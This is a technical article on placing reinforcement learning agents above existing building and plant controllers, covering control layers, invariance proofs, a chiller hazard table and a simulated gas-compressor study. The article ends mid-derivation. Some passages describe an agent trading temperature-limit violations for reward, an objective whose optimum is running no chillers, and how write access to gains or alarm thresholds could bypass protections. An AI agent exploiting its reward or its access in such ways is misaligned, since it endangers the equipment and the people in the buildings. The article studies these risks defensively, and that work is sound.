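# Reinforcement learning above existing safety controllers: what protection is kept and what it costs

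## How a learning agent sits above existing controllers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its decisions by trying them out and scoring the results. Engineers can connect the agent directly to the valves and motors of a building, factory or vehicle. They can also place it one level higher, as a supervisory agent that sends target values to the automatic controllers already running the equipment. For example, a supervisory agent can set a chilled water temperature of 44 °F (about 7 °C), and the existing controllers run the compressor to reach it. The devices that shut the machine down in an emergency stay in place and can still override the agent.

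Many large buildings cool their rooms with chilled water. The water flows through coils, picks up heat from the air and returns to a plant room, where a chiller (essentially a very large refrigerator) moves the heat into a second water circuit. Cooling towers outside then release the heat by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials on two chiller plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. Before the trials, a program of fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations decided which machines ran and set their targets. A reinforcement learning agent took over that job on alternate days, and energy use was about 9% lower than under the rules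 at the first site and 13% lower at the second.

### Feedback, setpoints and cascades

In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) defines control as actively adjusting a process's inputs to counteract disturbances and keep its outputs close to their setpoints, or target values. A regulating loop measures a quantity, compares it with the setpoint and acts on the difference. In a chiller, the loop measures the temperature of the water leaving the machine and makes the compressor work harder when the water is too warm.

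The crudest loop is an on/off thermostat. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, simulated a heated room under several kinds of controller, and the on/off version let the temperature swing by about 1.7 °C. A proportional controller is steadier, because it moves the valve in proportion to the error. It also settles slightly off target. If $K$ is the gain of the plant and $K_p$ the gain of the controller, a disturbance of size $\Delta$ leaves a permanent error of

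$$e_{ss} = \frac{\Delta}{1 + K K_p}.$$

With $K K_p = 8$, a 3 °C fall in outdoor temperature left the simulated room a third of a degree cold. A higher gain shrinks the error but brings the loop closer to instability. Engineers therefore add an integral term, which keeps accumulating the error until the error is gone, and sometimes a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The result is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

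$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int_0^t e(t')\,dt' + K_d\,\dot{e}$$

Here $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement, $\dot{e}$ is its rate of change, $u$ is the signal to the valve or motor at time $t$, and the gains $K_i$ and $K_d$ weight the integral and derivative terms. In buildings the derivative term is usually left off because heating and cooling respond slowly.

The integral term can also cause problems. In another simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a loop stayed active overnight while the heating plant was off. It accumulated eight hours of error, held the valve fully open after the morning restart and overshot the target by more than 6 °C. Standard remedies, such as disabling the controller along with the plant, kept the overshoot below half a degree. Even so, the failure is a reason not to treat a regulating loop as a protection, since it tries to hold a measured value near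 a target and can't always do so.

Controllers can also be arranged in a cascade, where the output of one becomes the setpoint of another. For example, a room-temperature controller sets the target flow of chilled water, and a flow controller moves the valve to reach it. The inner flow loop corrects a change in pipe pressure before the room warms up. A supervisory agent is the outermost controller in a cascade and uses a learned rule instead of the PID formula.

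### The layers of a plant and their time scales

Skogestad divides the control of an industrial plant, from bottom to top, into a regulatory layer, a supervisory layer and, where one exists, an optimisation layer. Each layer passes setpoints to the one below. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), economic decisions at the top recur every few hours or days, while the regulatory layer acts within seconds. The supervisory layer falls in between.

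| Layer | What it decides | Typical pace | In the chiller plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Economic targets, such as production levels | Hours to days | Operating goals and comfort limits from the building's managers |
| Supervisory | Setpoints for the loops below | Minutes | The agent, every five minutes (formerly the Sequence of Operations) |
| Regulatory | Valve positions and motor speeds | Seconds | The controller inside each chiller |

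Engineers can design the layers separately because the upper layer acts more slowly than the lower one. After a setpoint change, a simple loop with time constant $\tau$ has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$ of the distance at time $t$, or 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. If the upper layer moves again much sooner than that, the two layers start to interfere with each other. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the upper layer should be at least four times slower than the lower one, and preferably ten. If an agent acts every five minutes, loops with time constants of up to 75 seconds have at least four time constants to settle between actions.

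A single control interval does not suit every command. Luo and colleagues found that a new setpoint for water flow took effect within about five minutes, whereas chillers were not to switch on or off more than once in two hours. They used separate hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers. They gave the agent no control over the order in which the chillers take turns, which can change only every few weeks.

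The agent's setpoints also physically affect how well the controllers below it can work. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a plant where the agent sets the chiller's water temperature and PID controllers inside the building use that water to meet their own targets. Colder water makes their task easier, so an agent that saves energy by warming the water leaves them less margin to meet their targets. In a simulated plant in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), water above about 8 °C drove the pump to full speed, and the loop below could no longer hold the supply air temperature, even though nothing in the loop had failed.

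People did the supervisory job first. Skogestad dates process control as a discipline to about 1920, when large continuous plants such as refineries had one operator for each valve. Simple automatic controllers replaced that arrangement, and in 1939 the Taylor Instrument Company introduced the first general-purpose PID controller. Operators then adjusted setpoints instead of valves. From the mid-1970s they began to share this work with model predictive control, software that uses a model of the plant to compare possible sequences of moves. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID loops work reasonably well in most applications, but a significant financial gain usually requires something above them that optimises their setpoints. Often a person still does this. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from Skogestad's university, NTNU, lists manual control as still common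 and automatic real-time optimisation as rare. The learned agent, which Luo and colleagues adapted from earlier work on Google's data centres, takes over a job that operators, rule programs and optimisers did before it.

A supervisory agent supplies setpoints and schedules to a control loop without changing the loop's own settings. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish this kind of agent from agents that tune the loop's gains, agents that replace the loop, and hybrids with model predictive control.

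### Regulating loops, limit logic and trip systems

Engineers and researchers often call everything beneath the agent "low-level safety". The phrase covers three kinds of controller that differ a good deal in what they protect against and in what "certified" can mean for them.

Regulating loops are part of what the process industries call the basic process control system. *Basic Process Control System*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, excludes any safety function with a claimed safety integrity level (SIL) of 1 or more. SILs run from 1 to 4 and grade how dependably a safety function must work. For a control system outside the safety-related category, HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, allows plant owners to claim no better than one failure per 100,000 hours. That is roughly one failure in eleven years, a reasonable rate for a loop that cools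 water but a poor one for a system that prevents an explosion.

Limit and override logic also runs inside the control system, but it acts on commands. A common form is the selector, which takes signals for the same valve from two controllers, one holding the normal target and the other enforcing a limit, and passes on the higher or the lower signal. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building management system checked each of the agent's commands for safety and could modify it before it reached the equipment. An override is any event in which a lower layer changes or rejects the agent's command. Such logic can be very useful, but it tends to share computers, sensors and maintenance staff with the regulating loops, so one bad sensor or software update can disable both.

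A trip system is separate from normal control. It detects when a quantity passes a limit tied to a hazard and forces the equipment into a safe state. On a chiller, for example, a pressure switch stops the compressor. An interlock blocks commands that could start a hazard, whether they come from a person or a computer. HSE expects these protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, including in their power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures. For a supervisory agent, independence means that a fault in the agent or its data cannot also disable the safety function.

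The three still affect one another. HSE points out that failures of ordinary controls can raise the demand rate, which is how often a safety function has to act, and so raise the chance that the function fails when needed. Its guidance treats a demand rate of once a year or less as low. A regulating loop that keeps the plant well away from its trip limits therefore contributes to safety, even though it is not considered a safety function.

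Safety certificates mostly concern trip systems, and even there they cover less than the word suggests. The main standard for the process industries is IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), usually known by its number, IEC 61511. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the standard but certifies nothing; independent bodies do that. They typically certify a device, such as a sensor or a logic unit, against a companion standard, IEC 61508. Plant designers may also choose devices on the strength of a record of earlier use. HSE accepts a quoted SIL as useful evidence about a component, provided it comes with test intervals and fault-tolerance criteria, but still requires the plant's owner to confirm that the complete function achieves the level it needs. A certified pressure sensor wired to a valve that sticks protects nobody. (An office chiller lies outside the industries that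 IEC 61511 lists, and its cut-outs come under rules for refrigeration and pressure equipment.)

For a regulating loop, "certified" normally means only that the hardware passed product tests or that an engineer signed off the commissioning, and neither addresses hazards. Limit logic usually has no safety certificate either, but its owner still has to look after it. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* tells inspectors at major hazard sites to expect even protective functions below SIL 1 to have a clear specification, periodic testing, controlled access to the software and, "wherever reasonably practicable", independence from normal control. So when a developer describes an agent as sitting above certified controllers, it makes sense to ask which controllers they mean and what those controllers are certified for.

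### Reinforcement learning

At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the state, and selects an action. It then receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight.

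In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the state was a list of 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flows and which machines were on. The action was a list of 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller (40 to 52 °F) and the number of pumps in use. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes. A policy need not be complicated. The agent in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* learned essentially the rule that engineers already use, which is to keep the condenser water about 4 °C above the lowest temperature that evaporation could reach in the outside air and to start the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW. The agent beat a well-tuned version of that rule by 1.3%.

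Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks on records from the plant to predict how much energy each possible action would use over the next 15 minutes and whether it would push a temperature or flow past its limit. At every step, the software scored up to 100,000 candidate actions and discarded those with a predicted violation. It usually sent the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of steps, it explored by picking at random from the actions it had not discarded, favoring those that looked promising but uncertain.

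Exploration helps the agent learn how its actions affect energy use. Actions under the old rules had been so consistent that networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the other measurements alone. Such a network can predict past data well and still be useless for choosing a setpoint. The team got better models by training only on the agent's own, more varied data, although they had about ten times as much data from the rules.

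The same trial and error is dangerous because an agent may discover that an action is harmful only by taking it, and an overheated reactor cannot be reset as a simulation can. Researchers therefore usually train agents for chemical plants on simulators, as Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues noted in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), and the quality of the agent then depends heavily on that of the simulator. Adding limits to the learning problem helps only partly. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues observe in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) that the usual mathematical framework enforces limits on average, which is typically insufficient for engineering systems. A reactor that stays below its maximum temperature on average may still exceed it at times.

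Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and let the agent learn on the working plants. They could do this because the agent could choose only within fixed ranges, the building management system checked its commands, and the rule-based Sequence of Operations remained available as a backup. Control returned to the Sequence of Operations automatically if the agent exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Staff could also switch the agent off at any time.

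### The existing controllers as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning calls everything outside the agent the environment. For a supervisory agent that includes the pipes, the weather and the people in the building, and also every controller between the agent and the machinery. Luo and colleagues define it this way, counting the building management system and its safety checks among the things that determine what happens after an action. In symbols,

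$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \kappa(s_t, a_t),\ d_t\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the agent's command, $\kappa$ stands for what the lower controllers make of that command, $f$ is the physical plant and $d_t$ covers disturbances such as a hot afternoon. The agent never observes $f$ alone. Its data describe the plant and the controllers in combination, faults included.

In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F in the pipe. This was correct and useful under the existing calibration, but recalibrating the chiller's sensor would have changed the agent's environment without changing the agent. Trane's engineers deliberately made a similar change several times during the trials by revising the program that turned the agent's commands into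 equipment signals.

The safety case also begins with the position of $\kappa$ in the formula. A bad command reaches the compressor only in the form that the lower controllers pass on, so under certain conditions they can block for the agent whatever they reliably block for a human operator.

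## Why existing protections can survive, and which hazards they miss

If the lower controllers keep the plant safe under every command they accept, the plant stays safe no matter how the sender chooses them. Control theorists have a short proof of this for any policy, trained or not, but it applies to a real plant only under certain conditions. The hardest condition to check is that every hazard has its own protection.

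### The invariance argument

In the usual notation of control theory, the earlier formula for a plant and its low-level controllers becomes

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\ k(x(t), r(t)),\ w(t)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $r$ the agent's command, $k$ the low-level controllers and $w$ the disturbance, while $f$ is still the physical plant. Time $t$ counts the short steps of the low-level controllers, so one command from the agent can last for hundreds of steps. The state has to include anything the controllers store, such as the accumulated error in a PID loop, because that also affects the next state.

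The safe set $S$ contains the states in which the plant breaks no hazard limit. Let $R$ be the set of permitted commands and $W$ the set of disturbances that the designers allowed for. Suppose that

$$f\big(x, k(x, r), w\big) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S,\ r \in R,\ w \in W.$$

The assumption is that no permitted command, under any expected disturbance, can push the plant out of the safe set $S$ in a single step. A plant that starts in $S$ is therefore still in $S$ one step later and, by induction, at every step after that.

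The proof uses no property of the policy. The commands could come from a well-trained network, an untrained one, one with corrupted weights or a random number generator, as long as each command belongs to $R$. Ordinary code can check this. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) expresses the idea in reinforcement learning terms by defining a set of state-action pairs such that any policy confined to the set is safe from every starting state the set covers. Rosenthal (2026) applies the same idea in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, where a large language model supervises a simulated distillation column. The controllers below the model are unchanged, and a fixed, rule-based check examines each proposed setpoint, so the safety argument does not depend on "properties of the policy itself".

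An invented chiller makes the argument concrete. Each minute its regulating loop closes half the gap between the water temperature $x$ and the setpoint $r$, while disturbances shift the temperature by up to 1 °C either way:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(t) - x(t)\big) + w(t), \qquad 5 \le r \le 11, \quad -1 \le w \le 1.$$

The hazard is ice, so the water must stay above 0 °C. If it starts between 3 and 13 °C, the coldest it can be a minute later is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5) - 1 = 3$ °C, and the warmest is $\tfrac{1}{2}(13) + \tfrac{1}{2}(11) + 1 = 13$ °C. The water therefore always stays in that range, even if the agent picks a new setpoint at random every minute.

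In most machines, the one-step assumption is false for some of the states in $S$. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. Engineers therefore apply the induction to a smaller set inside $S$ that the plant cannot leave once it has entered. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) defines such a set as positively invariant. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) explains that a set is robustly positively invariant if every possible path from inside it stays there despite the disturbances.

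Vallon and Borrelli (2021), in *Data-Driven Strategies for Hierarchical Predictive Control in Unknown Environments*, measured the effect of restricting targets to the smaller set. They modelled a small radio-controlled car on tenth-scale Formula 1 tracks. A learned upper layer proposed a region of the track to aim for two seconds ahead, a predictive controller worked out the steering and acceleration, and a backup controller could follow the centre line at a steady 5 m/s. Their proof, also by induction, requires every target to be a state from which the backup controller can still keep the car on the track. With this requirement, the car finished three unfamiliar tracks within 5% of the fastest possible lap times. Without it, the upper layer could propose states that broke no limit but from which the backup controller could not keep the car on the track. The predictive controller then ran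 out of permissible moves at a sharp corner in the first 10% of each track.

When Vallon and Borrelli replaced the learned upper layer with a neural network, the proof did not change, because it did not depend on how that layer worked. It did depend on an exact model of the car and a correct set of recoverable states, and they estimated that set from random simulations. The uncertainty was therefore in the description of the machine rather than in the learned policy. This is usually preferable because engineers can test a brake or a cut-out far more thoroughly than a neural network, but the description still needs checking.

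A trip system makes the one-step property easier to establish, because near a limit it takes the agent's command out of the equation. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) gives the general form of this result: if a safe action is applied at the boundary of a suitable set, the learner may do anything in the interior. On real equipment the trip needs time to act, so it has to start before the plant reaches the limit. If the water can cool at a rate of at most $v$ and the cut-out takes a time $\tau$ to stop the cooling, then

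$$x_{\text{trip}} \ge x_{\text{hazard}} + v\tau.$$

If the water can cool by 1.5 °C a minute and the cut-out takes 20 seconds to act, the trip point must be at least 0.5 °C above freezing. An agent that finds a way to cool the water faster than the rate assumed when setting the trip point can freeze it before the cut-out acts, without altering the cut-out itself.

The property must also hold for every sequence of commands, because fast or badly timed changes can break a limit even when every constant setpoint is safe. Many commissioning tests don't establish this. A technician who holds each setpoint until the plant settles has shown only that the plant is safe at rest. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) treats safety at rest and safety during a change as separate requirements, and the invariance result in *Less Conservative Robust Reference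 Governors and Their Applications* (2024) covers only constant commands.

Both works are part of research on reference governors, programs that adjust a setpoint before it reaches a control loop. According to *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026), Gilbert and Kolmanovsky proved in 1999 that such a governor keeps a plant within its limits under bounded disturbances, provided the plant starts from an admissible state. The theory is much older than its use with learning agents.

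### What the argument needs from a real plant

The proof assumes that commands reach the machinery only through $k$. Suppose the agent's login on the building network also lets it change the gain of the invented chiller's loop, and the agent raises that gain from 0.5 to 2.1. Each correction then leaves an error 10% larger than the last, with the opposite sign. Water that began 1 °C above a setpoint of 5 °C falls below freezing within 20 minutes, although the setpoint never left the permitted range. Write access to alarm thresholds, timers or a manual mode creates the same problem. Listing everything the agent's account can write to is a better safeguard than describing what the agent normally writes.

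Designers sometimes deliberately give the agent wider access. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) let an agent choose both the temperature targets and the loop gains for a simulated polymer reactor. The gains then become part of the command, so the one-step property has to hold for every permitted combination of gains and targets. Brandner and Lucia argue that the arrangement should be safe within an "expert-certified parameter space", because experts designed the original recipe and controllers. This is reasonable, but someone still has to establish the boundaries of that space.

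The same holds for ordinary setpoints. If the invented chiller accepts a setpoint of 1 °C, the water settles at 1 °C in calm conditions and drops to −1 °C under the worst expected disturbances, even though the loop is correctly following the agent's setpoint. *Start-Up, Operation, and Maintenance Instructions* (2016), a manual for large Carrier chillers, describes such machines as safe and reliable "when operated within design specifications", but an agent that searches for savings has an incentive to try settings near the edge of those specifications.

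A separate range for each setting may not be enough either. A water temperature that is harmless at full flow can freeze a chiller at low flow, so $R$ has to exclude bad combinations as well as bad values. Luo and colleagues put 59 constraints on their agent's commands, and their software could guarantee all of them because it could check a command before sending it.

No such check is possible for disturbances. Suppose valves close across half the building, leaving the invented chiller with much less water to cool, and the water temperature drops by an extra 3 °C a minute instead of 1. With the setpoint at 5 °C, the water falls to 2 °C, then to 0.5 °C, and is below freezing after the third minute. The designers' list of disturbances also reflects how people used to run the plant. An agent that controls the rooms as well could let a whole building warm up overnight and cool it all at dawn,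 creating a load that the old supervisor never produced.

The plant also changes over time. Luo and colleagues describe how mineral scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months and years, and how cleaning restores it at once. An analysis based on figures for a clean chiller may not cover the same chiller five years later. The designers can widen $W$ to include ageing, which leaves the agent less freedom to act, or they can repeat the analysis periodically.

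The proof relies on independence when it assumes that $k$ stays the same whatever the agent does. Independence also requires that no single failed part disable both the control loop and the cut-out. If the invented chiller's temperature sensor reads 4 °C too high, a loop with a setpoint of 5 °C holds the real temperature near 1 °C, and disturbances take it down to −1 °C. A cut-out set at 1 °C that uses the same sensor then receives a reading of 3 °C and does nothing, whereas one with its own sensor would have stopped the compressor. Protections that still appear on the drawings can be lost in other ways too.

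The remaining condition concerns the safe set itself. Engineers build $S$ from a list of hazards, so that

$$S = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n,$$

where each $S_i$ contains the states in which one particular hazard limit holds. The induction protects the plant against the $n$ hazards on the list and against nothing else. If the motor of the invented chiller can overheat, the proof has nothing to offer, because the equation contains only a water temperature. A reward that discourages overheating does not repair this. It belongs to the policy, and the whole strength of the argument was that it did not rely on the policy.

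In the easiest simulated task in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent chooses how many chillers to run, with no constraints. Chillers use more power than anything else in the plant, so the optimal policy is to run none. In a real building, this policy would satisfy every protection on the machines, since a chiller that is off cannot freeze its water or overheat its bearings. But the rooms would get hot, which is uncomfortable in an office and dangerous in a clinic.

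### A hazard table for the chiller plant

The first practical step, before choosing a learning algorithm, is to list the hazards. It is best to start from each harm and work back to any device that protects against it, because a list that starts from the devices includes only hazards that a device already covers.

Manufacturers' manuals are a good source of limits for the chiller itself. Carrier's manual for the 19XL, for example, lists the temperatures at which the chiller's own controller intervenes. The table below is a worked example, not a description of any single plant, and combines some of those limits with operating limits from the trials by Luo and colleagues. The evaporator is the part of the chiller where cold refrigerant takes heat from the water. Response times given only as "seconds" are typical values and need testing on site.

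| Hazard and limit | What enforces it | Response time | Sensors used | Assumptions | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice in the evaporator: refrigerant below 33 °F (0.6 °C) | Chiller's controller stops the compressor | Seconds | Refrigerant temperature | Installer has set the chilled medium to water | The same computer may run the regulating loop |
| Overheated compressor: discharge gas or motor windings above 220 °F (104 °C), bearings above 185 °F (85 °C) | Chiller's controller stops the compressor | Seconds | One for each temperature | Sensors sit near the hottest points | Nothing limits how often the agent may cause a trip |
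| Failed temperature sensor: reading outside −40 to 245 °F (−40 to 118 °C) | Chiller's controller | 2 seconds | The sensor itself | A failed sensor gives an absurd reading | A wrong but plausible reading passes |
| Excess refrigerant pressure: limit set by the machine's design | Pressure switch stops the compressor | Seconds or less | The switch's own pressure element | Staff test the switch regularly | A stuck switch gives no warning |
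| Chillers switching too often: more than once in two hours | Hand-written rule for the number of chillers | Next five-minute step | On/off status and a clock | The rule runs outside the learned model | The rule may share the agent's computer |
| Supply water too warm: above 45 °F (7 °C) | Agent's own forecast, then return to the rule-based program | Five minutes or more | Thermometer on the main supply pipe | The forecast is accurate | Prevention depends on the agent |
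| Overheated rooms because too few chillers run | Nothing in the chiller | None | Room thermometers | Staff notice in time | Needs a minimum number of chillers or an independent override |

The chiller is much better protected than the people in the building. The upper rows mostly cover water that is too cold and equipment that is working too hard, and the maker built in a response to each. An agent that saves energy tends instead towards warmer water and fewer running machines, where the protections are slower, depend partly on the agent or don't exist. An engineer who checked only the chiller's own cut-outs would wrongly conclude that the agent was well contained.

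The sensor row includes errors too small for the controller to reject. Carrier's controller rejects a temperature reading only if it stays outside the sensor's physical range for two seconds, so it would miss the 2 °F disagreement between sensors that Luo and colleagues found. The disagreement did no harm in their trials, but if a sensor that reads too high also serves the freeze protection, it reduces the margin above freezing. Comparing two sensors on the same pipe would catch such an error, and the table shows where to add this check.

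Filling in the table takes longer than it looks. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but could not list all the rules in advance. They had never needed to write a rule against shutting down every chiller on a hot afternoon, for example, because the old program of fixed rules would not have done it. When a learning agent replaces that program, some unwritten protections disappear because they came from the way the program operated and not from any device.

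The team eventually ended up with 24 constraints on measured quantities, in addition to the 59 on commands. One of them set a temperature limit using a nested formula of half a dozen measurements and manager-chosen values. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the agent with no permissible action. Others were so tight that the old rules also violated them. In several cases, the team found that the old program was taking useful actions that the constraints prohibited the agent from taking, so they relaxed the constraints.

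Software can refuse a command, such as a setpoint of 60 °F, but it can only predict the 24 measured quantities, such as water temperature, and try to keep them within limits. Luo and colleagues added a safety margin to these predictions that grew with the disagreement among the neural networks, but they accepted small violations and gave no guarantee. That approach is sensible for a comfort limit. If a limit prevents injury or serious damage, something other than the agent should be listed under "what enforces it". Otherwise, the plant needs a new protection before the agent takes over.

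### Intact protections and hot compressors

*Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated offshore gas platform to test what happens when that entry is missing. The platform separates carbon dioxide from natural gas, compresses the treated gas for export and reinjects the rest. Its compressors share pipes, so a change in one part of the system disturbs the others. Proportional-integral (PI) controllers hold the pressures near their setpoints.

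Each compressor stage also has an anti-surge loop. Surge is a violent reversal of flow that occurs when too little gas passes through a centrifugal compressor, and it can wreck the machine. The loop prevents surge by recirculating some of the gas. Torraca Neto and colleagues left these loops, the PI controllers and the rest of the safety logic unchanged. The agent could only make small, bounded changes to five targets: one bypass flow and four pressures.

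The compressors also have temperature limits, because gas heats up as it is compressed. The limits ranged from 390 to 440 K (117 to 167 °C), depending on the stage. None of the lower controllers in the simulation enforced them. They were included only in the agent's reward, as a penalty that rose steeply once the temperature was more than 5 K over the limit. The reward also depended on how closely pressures and export flow followed their targets, with smaller penalties for recycled gas and abrupt moves.

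The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy through limited updates. Training ran for 200 episodes of 300 simulated seconds, about 17 hours of plant operation, and took 77.5 minutes on an ordinary workstation. The policy was a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and its 28 inputs included pressures, flows, two discharge temperatures and the elapsed time. Rewards levelled off after 80 to 100 episodes. The team used a single random seed, so they did not measure how much the result varies between training runs.

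The only disturbance in the test was a sudden 20 kg/s increase in the flow of gas into the system at 400 seconds, later than any training episode ran. Because the agent's inputs included the time, it also received values that did not occur in training. The team compared three supervisors above the same lower controllers: fixed setpoints, the agent, and a form of model predictive control that scored 16 random sequences of moves at each decision using the agent's objective.

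Compared with fixed setpoints, the agent reduced the plant's total tracking error (the absolute error added up over time) by about 54%, and a version that gives more weight to late errors by about 56%. Both results were within about 5% of those for predictive control, which needed about 55 times as much computing time. The agent's commands were gentler overall than predictive control's, but sharper just after the disturbance. The agent used about 7% more power than predictive control and slightly more than the fixed setpoints.

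It was the worst of the three at controlling temperature. It broke the limits about 80–90% more often than predictive control did, and its violations were about 40% larger in total. The lower layers worked as designed, but none of them was designed to keep the gas cool. The bounds on its commands did not prevent the violations, and neither did the anti-surge loops, which protect against a different hazard.

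Torraca Neto and colleagues attribute the violations to the use of penalties. A penalty reduces the agent's reward when it breaks a limit, so an agent that maximises its total reward will break the limit whenever better tracking adds more reward than the penalty removes. Penalties don't fully explain why the agent had more violations than predictive control, which worked with the same penalties. Part of the difference may come from how well each could predict the effects of its moves. Predictive control used a model to calculate the effects of each candidate move. The agent relied on 28 inputs, which did not include the temperature of the third carbon dioxide stage, where the worst excursions occurred.

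Penalties don't always have this result. Brandner and Lucia also penalised constraint violations in the reward for their polymer reactor, and their agents broke no limit in 50 simulated batches while finishing more than an hour sooner than a fixed recipe. The best agent that controlled the reactor's inputs directly, without the recipe and its loops, broke a limit in 1.54% of states, so the recipe and loops evidently helped a great deal. Still, 50 batches without a violation cannot rule out a violation rate of one batch in twenty, whereas a proof of invariance would cover every batch that met its conditions.

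The gas study also uses a simplified model of the platform that leaves out sensor noise, worn actuators and ageing equipment. Its comparison scores tracking, energy, temperature, control effort and computing time, but not surge, so it doesn't show how well the anti-surge loops worked under the agent. On a real platform, a high-temperature trip would probably stop the compressor before it was damaged. The agent's temperature excursions would then cause shutdowns and lost production, and the trip would have to act more often. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that practical use would require hard enforcement of the limits or a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

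## Choosing what the agent may command

The agent on the simulated gas platform could adjust only five targets. Designers can give an agent less authority or much more, and their choice determines which existing controllers remain between the agent and the machinery. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, distinguishes AI that suggests targets to operators, AI that enters the targets itself and AI that sets the valves. Between entering targets and setting valves, designers have at least three more options: letting the agent switch equipment and operating modes, change a controller's gains, or add a correction to its output.

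### Six interfaces

Four of the six correspond to terms in the equation of a feedback loop,

$$u = C_g(r - y) + b,$$

where $y$ is the measurement, $r$ the setpoint, $C_g$ the controller with its gains $g$, $b$ a correction added to the controller's output, and $u$ the signal that reaches the valve or motor. In an ordinary loop $b$ is zero. An agent can choose $r$, $g$, $b$ or $u$. If it switches equipment or modes, it decides which loops run at all, and if it only advises, a person makes the choice.

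| The agent commands | Protections still in force | New failure | Worth choosing when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operator | All of them, plus the operator's judgement | Operators approve bad advice out of habit | Decisions are far apart, or the agent is new |
| Setpoints | Regulating loops, limit logic, trips | Targets that are bad in combination or change too fast | The loops work well and the savings lie in better targets |
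| Modes, and equipment on or off | Interlocks, trips, and the loops of whatever is running | Too little equipment running, or too many starts | Most of the savings depend on how many machines run |
| Controller gains | Trips, and limits on the setpoint | An unstable or sluggish loop at a harmless setpoint | The plant changes so much that fixed gains work badly |
| A correction to the controller's output | Trips, and the loop, which resists the correction | The agent and the loop work against each other | The loop is sound but reacts late to something the agent can foresee |
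| Valves and motors directly | Trips and interlocks | Nothing corrects a wrong or missing command | No existing loop does the job, and there is a backup |

The order is approximate. An agent that can adjust a valve by at most 2% has less control over a plant than one that can shut down the plant's chillers.

If the agent only gives advice, every automatic protection stays in place and a person also reviews each suggestion. That person needs the time and a reason to disagree, and after approving a thousand good suggestions, they may not look closely at the next one.

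Switching equipment on and off leaves the other control loops unchanged, but starting a machine is often the riskiest part of its cycle. Control systems commonly bypass some trips during start-up, such as the low-flow trip on a pump that has no flow yet. The more often an agent starts machines, the longer they run without those trips. This is a reason to have fixed rules set minimum running times and the minimum number of machines, much as Luo and colleagues did with the number of chillers.

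The last three rows are easier to compare using the invented chiller. With an adjustable gain and a correction, its equation becomes

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + g\,\big(r(t) - x(t)\big) + b(t) + w(t).$$

Earlier, the gain $g$ was ½, the correction $b$ was zero, the setpoint was at least 5 °C and the disturbance $w$ was within ±1 °C. Under these conditions, the water never fell below 3 °C.

Suppose the agent controls the gain. Above $g = 2$ the loop is unstable, as in the earlier example, but a low gain is dangerous too. For gains up to 1, the worst disturbances can push the water down to $5 - 1/g$, which is 3 °C at a gain of 0.5 and 0 °C at a gain of 0.2. At a gain of 0.2 the loop is stable and its setpoint stays in the permitted range, but it responds too weakly to keep the water above freezing.

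Upper and lower limits on the gain solve this problem in such a simple loop. They may not be enough when the controller has an integral term. Take a tank whose level differs from its setpoint by $x$, and let $z$ be the accumulated difference:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - K_p\,x(t) - K_i\,z(t), \qquad z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t).$$

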